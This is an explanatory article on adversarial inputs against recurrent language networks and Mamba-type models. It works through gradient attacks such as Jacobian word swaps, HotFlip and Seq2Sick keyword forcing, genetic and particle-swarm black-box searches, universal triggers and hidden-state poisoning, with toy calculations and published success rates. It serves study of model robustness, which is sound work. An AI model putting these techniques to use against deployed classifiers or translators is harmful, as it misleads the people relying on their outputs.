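# Adversarial and evolved inputs that make recurrent language networks fail

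## What is a recurrent language network, and what counts as making it fail?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step it updates a vector called its hidden state, which stores information about the text so far. Through much of the 2010s, these networks did much of the work in machine translation and text classification. In 2016 researchers began to publish altered texts that caused the networks to make errors. For example, after a few words are swapped in a negative film review, a network may label it positive even though a person would still read it as negative. Later work added nonsense strings that networks label with high confidence, and short phrases that cause errors when inserted into many different texts.

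Some searches for these inputs use the network's gradients, which measure how its output changes with each number inside it. Others evolve a population of candidate texts by recombining and mutating the better ones, without access to the network's internals. Most of the classic experiments attacked older networks that Transformers have since replaced, but recurrent layers have returned in large language models.

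### From words to a label

A network computes with numbers, so a program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. Training sets the numbers in the table, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings.

The simplest recurrent network then applies one formula over and over:

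```
h_t = tanh(w h_(t-1) + u x_t)
```

Here x_t is the embedding of the token at step t, h_(t-1) is the hidden state computed from the earlier tokens, and h_t is the new state. The weight u sets how much the current token counts, and w sets how much of the old state carries over. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. In a real network, w and u are matrices and the states are long vectors. The network still uses the same weights at every position, as *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains, so it can handle texts of any length.

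A toy version that uses single numbers instead of vectors can be checked by hand. Let w = 0.5 and u = 1, let the starting state be 0, and let the label be positive if the last state is above 0. The text is "dull little film", and its words have the values −0.8, 0.1 and −0.1.

| Step | Word | x_t | 0.5 × h_(t-1) + x_t | h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull | −0.8 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | −0.664 |
| 2 | little | 0.1 | −0.332 + 0.1 = −0.232 | −0.228 |
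| 3 | film | −0.1 | −0.114 − 0.1 = −0.214 | −0.211 |

The last state is −0.211, so the label is negative. Word order matters a good deal because each step halves the old state before adding the new word, so earlier words have less effect on the final state. With the same words in reverse, "dull" comes last, no later step reduces its effect, and the final state is −0.650.

Real networks have a milder form of the same bias. Jurafsky and Martin note that the final state reflects the end of a sentence more than its beginning. One remedy is to compute the label from the average of all the hidden states. In the toy network this average is −0.368, so the label stays negative. According to a Stanford lecture (2022), the mean or maximum of all the states usually works better than the last state alone. Whichever of these it uses, a real classifier converts it into one score per label, then converts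 the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the label it outputs.

### Gates

Fading is a problem for language because a word can depend on one that came several words earlier. In the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the verb "were" agrees with the plural "flights", but the singular "airline" comes between them. The simple network has trouble retaining the plural for that long. Training it to do so is also hard, because the training signal shrinks as it passes back through many steps.

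The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, c_t, that stores information for longer, and three gates that control what happens to it. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry, keeping the entries where the gate is near 1 and erasing those where it is near 0.

```
f_t = σ(U_f h_(t-1) + W_f x_t)        forget gate: what to keep of the old store
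i_t = σ(U_i h_(t-1) + W_i x_t)        add gate: what to let in
o_t = σ(U_o h_(t-1) + W_o x_t)        output gate: what to show now
g_t = tanh(U_g h_(t-1) + W_g x_t)     the candidate new content
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t       the updated store
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                 the hidden state
```

The function σ maps numbers to the range from 0 to 1, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and each U and W is a learned matrix. The current token x_t appears in every gate, so an attacker who swaps a word changes both what enters the store and how much of the earlier text remains there.

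Two variants are common in this literature. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative of the LSTM. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left and joins their states, which makes the beginning of the text more likely to influence the output.

### Transformers, state space models and mixtures of the two

A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate record of every earlier token instead of a running state. At each new token, its attention layers compare a query with all those records and blend the ones that match best. This makes it easy to retrieve an exact detail from far back in the text, but memory use grows with the text's length, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of that length.

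State space models go back to a state of fixed size. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, give the general form:

```
h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t
y_t = C_t h_t
```

The output y_t depends on the past only through h_t, as in an LSTM. The update no longer passes the old state through a tanh, so it is linear in h_(t-1), which allows much faster training on long texts.

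In Mamba, the best-known model of this family, the multipliers depend on the token. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes how the network computes a positive step size Δ_t from the current token and sets A_t = exp(Δ_t A). If an entry of A is −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state in that entry, and a step size of 5 keeps less than 1%. The step size also sets how strongly the new token writes to the state. So Mamba has something very like a forget gate, which is again controlled by the input text.

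Linear attention is a closely related method that compresses the past into a fixed-size matrix instead of storing a record for each token. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu count it as recurrent because most versions fit the same pair of equations.

Few current models are fully recurrent. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 101 entries in a gallery of language-model designs. Fifteen pair linear-attention layers with ordinary attention, seven have Mamba-type or similar recurrent layers, and only one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention. Combining recurrent layers with attention is more common among the strongest models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the designs of eleven leading open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) as of September 2026. Five have recurrent layers, all of the linear-attention kind, and all eleven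 have some way of looking up individual tokens. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026, are linear-attention layers.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found evidence that these hybrids need their recurrent layers, as well as attention, to recall information. They gave hybrid models a prompt with eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the partner of one word. The models were right at least 99% of the time. Removing only the earliest recurrent layer cut accuracy to 5% or less, even though every attention layer remained. In Qwen3.5-9B, they also replaced the output of one recurrent block with its output from a prompt that asked about a different word. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 97 to 99% of cases. In these models the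 recurrent layers build the query and attention performs the lookup, so an input that corrupts the recurrent state could plausibly send attention to the wrong place. However, the task was artificial, and the experiment did not test inputs designed to mislead the model.

### Three ways to fail

An adversarial example begins as an input that the network handles correctly. Someone then alters it so that the network errs although the right answer has not changed. A survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), gives the usual formula, in which f is the network, x the original and x' the altered input:

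```
minimise ‖x − x'‖   subject to   f(x) = l,   f(x') = l',   l ≠ l'
```

The formula describes a search for the nearest input that gets a different label. It doesn't refer to the right answer, so it relies on nearby inputs having the same right answer, which is a much safer assumption for pictures than for sentences.

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked an LSTM that averages its outputs over all steps and labels film reviews with 90% accuracy. One review contained the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the network labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. Their search changed the three uses of "terrible" to "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", and replaced "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The network then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence,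 although the review was still negative.

A fooling input has no correct label, but the network still gives it one with high confidence. Suppose training accidentally gave the word "Tuesday" the value 0.9 in the toy network. The text "Tuesday Tuesday Tuesday" then produces the states 0.716, 0.851 and 0.868, close to the ceiling of 1. A classifier that turned distance from 0 into confidence would label this text as praise with high confidence. The idea comes from image recognition, where evolutionary search produced pictures that looked like static to people but that networks labelled with near certainty.

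A universal trigger is one short token sequence that causes errors when added to many different inputs. "Tuesday" is one for the toy network, because any text that ends in it gets a positive label, however long or negative the text is. The old state is never below −1, so half of it is never below −0.5, and adding 0.9 always gives at least 0.4. For example, "Dull little film Tuesday" ends at 0.661.

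If the toy network read its label from the average state, one "Tuesday" would not change the label, because the average would still be −0.110. A second "Tuesday" would raise the average to 0.080 and change the label. Real networks have many more numbers in their state and no such simple bound, but the example shows why the way a network reads out its label matters to an attacker.

### What the attacker can see

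The network under attack is called the victim model, and attacks differ in how much access to it they require. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a test of the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the model's outputs.

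What comes back makes a large difference. With score-only access the attacker gets the probabilities as well as the label, and can notice that one swap has lowered the model's confidence from 78% to 70% and build on it. Alzantot and colleagues worked under this condition. With label-only access there is nothing to notice until the label flips. Searches of this type often start at the other end, with a heavily altered text that the model already gets wrong, and then improve the substitutions while the error persists. (The literature also has the names soft-label and hard-label for these two kinds of access.)

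Both kinds of search need many queries, which a real service may not allow, as *SEP-Attack* (2026) points out. An attacker can instead develop the altered text on their own model and then submit it to the victim model. If the victim model also gets it wrong, the attack has transferred.

### How to count successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds an error within its limits. Researchers normally attack only inputs that the model already gets right, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. A model with 90% accuracy and a 50% attack success rate therefore answers 45% of all inputs correctly under attack.

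An attack's success rate depends on the limits placed on it. Alzantot and colleagues allowed at most 20 rounds of search and changes to at most 20% of a film review's words, and they counted anything beyond that as a failed attack. They say that a looser limit would raise the success rate but lower the quality of the texts. Studies therefore also report the perturbation rate, the percentage of words changed. In the "horrific" review, five of the 40 words were changed, a rate of 12.5%.

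The choice of texts can change the success rate even more. In one comparison in *PivotAttack* (2026), the same search against the same victim succeeded on 12.9% of texts from Yelp, a business review site, and on 51.5% of texts from MR, a collection of film reviews. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the data and the limits on the attack.

Researchers still use these measures and still test attacks on LSTMs. *OASIS* (August 2026), a label-only method, reports success rate, perturbation rate and semantic similarity for both a word-level LSTM and the language model Qwen2.5.

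### Why text is harder to attack than images

The early attacks on neural networks altered images and relied on making very small changes to a pixel's brightness, which text doesn't allow because it is made of discrete symbols. An attacker computes the gradient and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, and the picture looks the same to a person.

Words come from a list, and there is nothing between one word and the next. In the toy network, the label of "dull little film" turns positive when the last word's value exceeds 0.114. An attacker could set a pixel to 0.12, but to replace a word they have to find one in the dictionary that has a value above 0.114 and also means "film", and there may not be one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) met this difficulty in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, the first study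 of its kind for recurrent networks. Their dictionary had 10,000 words, each a point in a space of 128 dimensions.

Trying every combination of word replacements is also impractical. If each word in a 20-word sentence can stay the same or be replaced by any of eight others, there are about 12 billion billion versions of the sentence.

Every change to a text is also visible, even one that a reader may not mind, such as replacing "kids" with "youngsters". An attack on text therefore has to aim for changes that a reader accepts, but it isn't obvious how to measure acceptability. Counting changed words gives the same score to replacing "terrible" with "horrific" as to replacing it with "superb". Distance between embeddings is also unreliable, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings.

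Changing a single word can change the correct answer. If "superb" replaces "terrible" in a short review, the network's label may well flip to positive, but the correct label flips too, so the network has made no mistake. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the early work, found that only a limited number of the studies it reviewed took this into account.

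## How do gradients find the words that change a recurrent network's decision?

An attacker with white-box access can calculate from the network's weights how strongly each word of a text affects the label, and in which direction a word's embedding would have to move to change that label. They don't have to try replacement words one by one, but the calculation gives only a direction in embedding space, and they still need a word. Gradient attacks on recurrent networks differ mainly in how they turn the direction into a word.

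### Unrolling the network

In a network without loops, the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient by multiplying the rates of change along the path from input to output. A recurrent network has a loop, because each state feeds into the next, but a text has a fixed number of words, so one can write the loop out in full. This is called unrolling. For the toy network and the three words of "dull little film", it gives:

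```
h_3 = tanh(0.5 × tanh(0.5 × tanh(x_1) + x_2) + x_3)
```

The chain rule now applies. Where tanh has the value h, its slope is 1 − h², so the slopes at the three steps are 0.559, 0.948 and 0.956. Each step further back multiplies in another slope and another weight of 0.5:

```
word 3:  0.956                                   = 0.956
word 2:  0.956 × 0.5 × 0.948                     = 0.453
word 1:  0.956 × 0.5 × 0.948 × 0.5 × 0.559       = 0.127
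```

The same calculation for the earlier states fills a table called the Jacobian, which lists how strongly each input step moves each output step.

| Input word | effect on h_1 | effect on h_2 | effect on h_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.559 | 0.265 | 0.127 |
| little | 0 | 0.948 | 0.453 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0.956 |

The zeros occur because a word can't affect a state that the network computed before reading it. Only the last column matters to an attacker, because the label depends on the final state, which is −0.211. Suppose the attacker can raise one word's value by 0.3. For "film", the Jacobian predicts a new final state of −0.211 + 0.3 × 0.956 = 0.076. The true value is 0.086, so the label flips to positive. The same change to "dull" gives a true final state of −0.164, so the label stays negative.

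Late words lose this advantage if the network's label is computed from the average of its states. Each word's effect on the average is the mean of its row in the table, which is 0.317 for "dull", 0.467 for "little" and 0.319 for "film". The last word, which had seven and a half times the influence of the first, now has about the same influence. The average is also harder to change. Raising "film" by 0.3 only brings the average to −0.269, which is far from enough to flip the label.

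Gradients fade more slowly in an LSTM than in the toy network. Along the direct path through an LSTM's store, each step multiplies the gradient by the forget gate. A gate at 0.95 still passes 36% of the gradient after 20 steps, whereas a factor of 0.5 passes about a millionth. But the network has to learn such high gate values. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, measured gradients at every word position in BiLSTMs that label long texts. After the first 500 training reviews, the gradient in the middle of a text was around 10⁻⁶ in the BiLSTM that used only its end states. In versions that averaged their states or took the maximum, it was nearly the same at every position. The gap narrowed with further training, particularly with more data.

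However, averaging didn't make those networks robust. When Maini and colleagues padded film reviews with unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, accuracy dropped a lot for both the averaging network and the plain BiLSTM. Networks that took the maximum of the states held up better. Averaging gives an attacker less to gain from the last word, but it also lets every irrelevant word slightly affect the decision.

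State space models have a built-in bias towards recent words. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that if every multiplier on the old state lies between 0 and 1, as in Mamba, a token's influence on a later output shrinks exponentially with distance. They found this pattern in Mamba models of several sizes, both before and during training. They also added random noise to small pictures that a Mamba network classified by reading them as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Noise in the first 32 pixels cut accuracy from 67.4% to 65.8%, while noise in the last 32 cut it to 12.6%. The test used pixels and random noise rather than words and gradients, but it suggests that attacks on such a network would be most effective at the end of the input.

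### From a gradient back to a word

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues used unrolling to bring a Jacobian attack over from image networks to recurrent ones. Here f is the network, x the text, D the dictionary and J the Jacobian:

```
1  y ← f(x)
2  x* ← x
3  while f(x*) = y:
4      select a word position i in x*
5      w ← the word z in D for which sgn(x*[i] − z) is closest to sgn(J[i, y])
6      x*[i] ← w
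7  return x*
```

Lines 1 and 2 record the current label and make a working copy of the text. Line 3 starts a loop that runs until the label changes. Line 4 picks a word to change but doesn't specify how. Line 6 puts the new word in, and line 7 returns the altered text after the loop ends.

Line 5 chooses the replacement word. For each of the 128 coordinates of word i's embedding, J[i, y] gives the rate at which the current label's score rises as that coordinate rises. The attacker wants to lower that score, so the new word should have a lower coordinate where the rate is positive and a higher one where it is negative. Since x*[i] − z is positive exactly where the candidate word z has the lower coordinate, the algorithm looks for the z that makes the signs of x*[i] − z best match the signs of the gradient J[i, y].

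For example, suppose embeddings have four coordinates and the gradient has the signs + − + +. A candidate whose differences have the signs + − + − agrees in three places, while one with + + − − agrees in only one, so the first is chosen. It is chosen even if its fourth coordinate moves far enough in the wrong direction to cancel the effect of the other three, because only the signs are compared. In the toy network, a replacement for "film" with a value of −0.09 would match the desired sign just as well as one with a value of 0.9.

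Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that averages its states and labels film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on a little over 2,000 reviews and kept 500 for testing. Their algorithm caused an error on each of 2,000 training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review. The reviews averaged 71.06 words.

The 100% success rate is less informative than it seems, because the loop has no limit on the number of changes and stops only when the label flips. The number of changes is more informative. The attack changed about 13% of the words on average, which is under the 20% limit that Alzantot and colleagues later set for film reviews, although some reviews may have needed many more changes. The attacked reviews were also training reviews, which the network had partly memorised, since it classified 100% of them correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews. Papernot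 and colleagues gave no attack results for the test reviews, so it isn't clear whether those would have needed more changes or fewer.

The algorithm could replace any word in a review with any other word in the dictionary, even if that changed the review's meaning. One review read "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The altered version began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", and the network labelled it positive. A reader would probably still take the ungrammatical version as negative, so this is a real error. But the algorithm could also replace "awful" with "excellent", so in other cases the network may have correctly labelled a review whose meaning had changed. Papernot and colleagues left preserving grammar and meaning to future work.

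They also used the whole Jacobian to attack a small recurrent network that turns one sequence of numbers into another. To change one output step and leave the others alone, they looked for an input step that strongly affected that output step but had little effect on the others. Changing one value at input step 4 and one at step 6 was enough to alter output steps 5 and 8. They had built the training data so that each output depended on the input one or two steps earlier, and the Jacobian reflected those delays. They showed this for a single sequence and did not measure a success rate.

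### Scoring every possible swap at once

Matching signs ignores how steep the gradient is and how far the new word lies from the old one. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) derived a score that uses both. They write each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Swapping token a for token b then only changes the 1 at place a to 0 and the 0 at place b to 1.

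Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. To a first approximation, the change in L is the gradient times the change in the input, added up over all entries. All but two of the entries stay the same, which leaves:

```
change in L  ≈  ∂L/∂x_i(b) − ∂L/∂x_i(a)  =  (e_b − e_a) · g_i
```

The second form follows because looking up an embedding is a linear operation. The embeddings of the two tokens are e_a and e_b, and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. A swap scores high if it moves the embedding far in a direction in which the loss rises steeply. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give g_i for every position, and scoring each swap then takes only a little arithmetic. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single-character swaps, and without the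 gradient an attacker would have to run the network on each.

The score is an estimate, and it becomes less accurate as the jump between tokens gets longer. If an attacker wants to raise the final state of the toy network, replacing "film" with a word of value 0.15 scores 0.25 × 0.956, or about 0.24. Replacing "dull" with a word of value 0.9 scores 1.7 × 0.127, or about 0.22, so the first swap looks better. But the first swap actually raises the final state by 0.25, and the second raises it by 0.32. The score underestimates the second swap because "dull" lies on a flat part of the tanh curve, and the gradient there doesn't reflect how the curve steepens on the way to 0.9.

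Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each swap and use beam search, which keeps the best few partly altered texts at every stage. They treat an inserted or deleted character as a series of swaps, because it shifts all later characters in the word by one place.

Only one of the two attacked networks was recurrent. It reads characters, uses a convolutional layer to build a vector for each word, and passes these vectors to a two-layer LSTM that sorts news items into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, but no change could produce another word in the network's vocabulary, so "mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon". Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved an item about Soweto's 100th birthday from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. With a beam width of ten, the attack made the network misclassify more than 90% of the items with at least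 90% confidence. To cause errors with over 50% confidence, it had to change 4.18% of the characters on average. A search that tried random character changes did far worse.

Much of this damage occurs before the input reaches the LSTM. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that changing one character often moved the vector that the earlier layers produce for a word close to those of unrelated words. The nearest neighbours of "loral", an altered "local", included "moral" and "coral". The LSTM then receives input resembling a different sentence, so these success rates reflect weakness in the character layers at least as much as in the recurrent ones.

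The second network attacked was a word-level convolutional network for film reviews, which has no recurrent layers. The attack could replace a word only with one that had a similar embedding and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, it made the network mislabel only 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly.

The swap score has remained in use longer than the networks it was first applied to. Searches for universal triggers use it, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) traces the use of gradient-guided token swaps in later attacks on search systems and large language models.

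### Attacking a network that writes

A sequence-to-sequence model, such as a translator, uses one recurrent network, the encoder, to read the source and a second, the decoder, to write the output word by word. Its output can be wrong in many more ways than a classifier's label, so an attacker first has to decide what counts as a failure. Merely changing the output is too easy. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) report in *Seq2Sick* that a single HotFlip word swap changed 98.8% of translations, though the change could be as trivial as a different article.

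Cheng and colleagues therefore set two harder goals: an output that differs from the original at every position, and an output that contains certain keywords anywhere in the sentence. In their example, changing one verb in a translation would have a policeman arrest protesters instead of helping them.

The attack needs a loss that a gradient can reduce for each goal. At every position, the decoder scores each word in its vocabulary and outputs the word with the highest score. To make a keyword appear, the attack uses as its loss the gap between the keyword's score and the highest score among the other words, measured at the position where that gap is smallest. When the gap closes, the keyword appears in the output. For several keywords, the attack adds up the gaps and skips positions that already hold a keyword, so that two keywords don't compete for the same position.

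The full problem has two more terms and a constraint. Here x_i is the embedding of source word i, and δ_i is the change to it:

```
minimise    loss + λ₁ × Σ ‖δ_i‖ + λ₂ × Σ distance from x_i + δ_i to the nearest word
subject to  every x_i + δ_i is the embedding of a real word
```

To satisfy the constraint, Cheng and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which moves every embedding back to a real word after each step, so that the next gradient comes from an actual sentence. They also tried finding the best changes in continuous space and only then moving each altered embedding to the nearest word, but this failed on all 100 news sentences they tested because the nearest word was too far away. The λ₂ term helps by keeping the search out of regions of the embedding space that contain few words.

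The λ₁ term keeps most words unchanged. It is called a group lasso because it treats all the coordinates of one word as a group. At each step it shortens every δ_i by the same fixed length, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that. If the fixed length is 1, changes of length 0.5 and 3 become 0 and 2, so the first word returns to its original. The more common penalty, on squared length, would shrink both changes by the same proportion and never remove either, so nearly every word in the sentence would end up different.

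The attacks targeted LSTM summarisers and an English-to-German LSTM translator. The ranges in the table cover three sets of news sentences, which averaged 30 to 36 words per sentence. The sentences for translation averaged 11.5 words.

| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translation: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different at every position | 84–86% | 2.2–2.9 | 89% | 3.5 |
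| One keyword | 99.6–99.8% | 2.0–2.3 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 88–97% | 5.0–5.6 | 91% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 37–43% | 8.9–9.4 | 70% | 5.3 |

The attack reached 84% to 100% in every setting except three keywords, but these results are somewhat weaker than they look. In the first row, outputs only had to differ position by position, so a summary with the same words in different positions could count as a success. One successful attack turned "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" into "a vision for the world", which takes three of its five words from the original. In translation, the 5.3 changed words are nearly half of an average sentence.

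Some successful keyword attacks barely count as errors by the summariser. One attack got "police arrest" into the summary of a report on food shortages in North Korea by replacing "korea" with "detectives" and "entering" with "apprehended". The resulting summary, "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages", is nonsensical, but it reflects the altered text fairly. Other cases look more like real failures. One report said that Slobodan Milosevic had ordered his army back to barracks. Replacing "ordered" with "jean-sebastien" changed the summary from that news to "nato may not attack kosovo".

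Forcing the network to write a particular sentence would be harder than forcing a keyword, because a keyword can appear anywhere, while a chosen sentence fixes the word at every position. Cheng and colleagues argue that the input space is finite while the output space is almost infinite, and that such a model cannot produce some sentences. A rough count supports them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word outputs. An attacker who may change three words of a 30-word source can make about 4 × 10¹⁵ altered sources, and each gives one output. Nearly all possible outputs are therefore out of reach, probably including many sensible ones.

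### Computing the change as the text arrives

Unrolling needs the complete text before the attack can begin. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, dropped this requirement by treating the hidden state as something to steer, as an engineer would steer a machine with a controller. At each step, the attack uses only the current state and the current input:

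```
d_t = α × sgn(∇_h V · ∂f/∂x)
```

V measures how far the state is from the region where the network gives the right label, f is the network's update rule, and α caps the size of the change d_t. In the toy network, an attacker who wants a positive label adds α to each word as it arrives. With α = 0.2, the states become −0.537, 0.031 and 0.115, and the label flips. The attacker has to alter "dull" without knowing how many words will follow, even though that change contributes little to the result.

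This suits continuous signals, such as sound, where any small change is possible. On motion-sensor readings, the attack made a GRU misclassify between 21% and 100% of the signals, depending on the activity. In a simpler test with sine waves, it was about as effective as a change optimised over the whole sequence.

The evidence on text is limited. Deka and colleagues attacked an LSTM that labels film reviews with 82.7% accuracy. They used the language model GPT-2 and part-of-speech tags to shortlist 20 replacements for each word, then took the closest one that lay in the direction indicated by the gradient. They reported two altered reviews but no success rate. In one, "really bad" became "really fantastic" and the label went from 99.99% negative to 97.88% positive, although the review still called the film "garbage". In the other, a positive review came to describe the story as "extremely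 flawed", so the network's new negative label was arguably right. They also pointed out that the list is short enough for an attacker to try every word, which would make the gradient unnecessary.

### Gradient attacks on Mamba

Published gradient attacks on the newer recurrent language models are scarce. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) describes one on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The attack combines two older ideas, following the sign of the gradient and then projecting back to real tokens, and repeats both steps 50 times. It lowers the multipliers that set how much of the old state survives each token, and relies on the lost memory to produce errors. Its loss doesn't involve the model's answer. Accuracy on prompts with step-by-step reasoning fell from 72.3% to 19.8%.

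The gradient may not be essential here either. Le Mercier and colleagues searched for token sequences that overwrite Mamba's state. In their basic search, they tried 1,000 random tokens at each position and kept the best one.

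## How does evolutionary search find failures without seeing inside the network?

An attacker can run an evolutionary search without gradients, using only the victim model's scores to tell which altered texts are closer to causing an error. Alzantot and colleagues built the best-known search of this kind, and researchers usually compare new ones with it.

### Changing one word

The algorithm relies on a routine called Perturb, which changes one word of a text in four steps:

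1. Pick a word at random. Words with many close synonyms have a higher chance, and articles and prepositions have none.
2. Look up the eight nearest words in an embedding table, and drop any that lie further away than a set distance.
3. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding words according to a language model.
4. Try each of the four in the text, submit the results to the victim model, and keep the word that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

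Only step 4 uses the victim model. Step 2 uses a separate embedding table, which Alzantot and colleagues first adjusted with counter-fitting. This moves synonyms together and opposites apart, so fewer opposites turn up as candidates. Step 3 removes words that have roughly the right meaning but sound wrong in the sentence.

### One generation by hand

The search applies Perturb to the original text 60 times, which gives a first population of 60 texts with one change each. It then runs this loop for up to 20 generations:

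```
1  fitness of each text = the victim's probability for the wrong label
2  if the victim gives the fittest text the wrong label, stop and return it
3  copy the fittest text unchanged into the next generation
4  repeat 59 times:
       draw two parents, with chances proportional to fitness
       build a child by taking each word from one parent or the other at random
       apply Perturb to the child
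```

The network correctly labels the 15-word review "A dull film with a silly plot, terrible acting and a very long final scene" as negative, and the attacker wants to change the label to positive. This example uses a population of four texts instead of 60, and all the fitness values below are invented.

| Text | Change | Fitness | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | terrible → horrific | 0.24 | 40% |
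| B | silly → daft | 0.16 | 27% |
| C | dull → drab | 0.12 | 20% |
| D | film → movie | 0.08 | 13% |

A is the fittest, but the network still labels it negative, so the search copies A into the next generation and starts producing children. Suppose it draws A and B as parents. They differ at only two words, so a child has a one in four chance of inheriting both "horrific" and "daft". If it does, Perturb then changes one more word, say "dull", for which the language model leaves "drab", "dreary", "bland" and "boring" as replacements. The search submits all four versions to the network, gets probabilities for positive of 0.44, 0.39, 0.52 and 0.31, and keeps "bland" because it scores highest.

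The child now reads "A bland film with a daft plot, horrific acting and a very long final scene". At the start of the next generation, the network labels this text positive, so the search stops. Three of the 15 words have changed, which is the 20% that Alzantot and colleagues allowed.

Mixing helped here because A and B each contained a useful swap and the child got both. It works less well when swaps interfere with each other. It can also combine words that each fit the sentence alone but not together, since the language model checks only the word that Perturb is replacing. The weaker texts, C and D, still have a combined one-in-three chance of being picked in each draw, which keeps some variety in the population.

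A full run of the search takes nearly 5,000 queries. Each call to Perturb submits up to four texts, so a generation of 60 needs about 240 queries.

### The test on an LSTM

Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB film reviews, limited to 100 words each, that their LSTM had labelled correctly. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A successful attack took 43.5 seconds on one graphics card.

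They compared this with a simpler search that applies Perturb repeatedly to a single text, without a population. It succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words on average. The gap is large, but the simpler search is a weak baseline. Perturb chooses its word at random, so the search can use up the 20% allowance on words that hardly matter, and the 19% average suggests that this often happened. A more sensible greedy search would first work out which words matter. The experiment shows only that using a population works better than making repeated random swaps in one text.

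The same paper reports a 70% success rate on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model attacked in this test is not recurrent. It adds up the word embeddings of each sentence and passes the two sums through ordinary layers, so it has no hidden state and ignores word order.

### Particle swarms and more candidate words

In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) changed both the list of candidate words and the search. Their candidates come from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word may replace another if they have the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

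This gives many more candidates. Words in IMDB reviews have an average of 13.9 substitutes, compared with 3.4 under Alzantot and colleagues' rules and 3.6 in WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms. But some are only loosely related to the original word. The candidates for "pie" include "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham", though these swaps are harmless in most film reviews.

The search is particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocks of birds. Each particle is one version of the text. The search records the best version that each particle has reached and the best that the whole swarm has reached, and moves particles towards these records by copying words from them. Every word position d has a velocity v, which sets the chance of copying:

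```
v_d  ←  ω v_d + (1 − ω) × [ I(own best, current) + I(swarm best, current) ]
chance of copying the word at position d  =  σ(v_d)
```

I is 1 if the two texts have the same word at position d and −1 if they don't. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search and is 0.5 halfway through. At that point, a word that had velocity 0 and differs from both records gets a velocity of −1, which gives it a 27% chance of being replaced when the particle moves. The formula therefore makes particles rather slow to replace words that differ from both records.

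Whether a particle moves also depends on chance. Early on, it moves towards its own record with probability 0.8 and towards the swarm's with probability 0.2. These probabilities gradually swap, so the particles explore separately at first and gather later. After each move, the search may change a word at random. The probability of this change is 0.8 when a tenth of the words have changed and zero when half have.

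Zang and colleagues attacked a BiLSTM that takes the maximum of its states. They used 1,000 inputs that the network classified correctly from each of three collections: IMDB, short film-review sentences from SST-2, and entailment pairs from SNLI. They again set the population to 60, with 20 rounds, and allowed at most 25% of the words to change. The greedy search in the table first ranks the words by importance, then replaces them in that order.

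| Candidates | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues' rules | Genetic | 86.9% | 67.7% | 44.4% |
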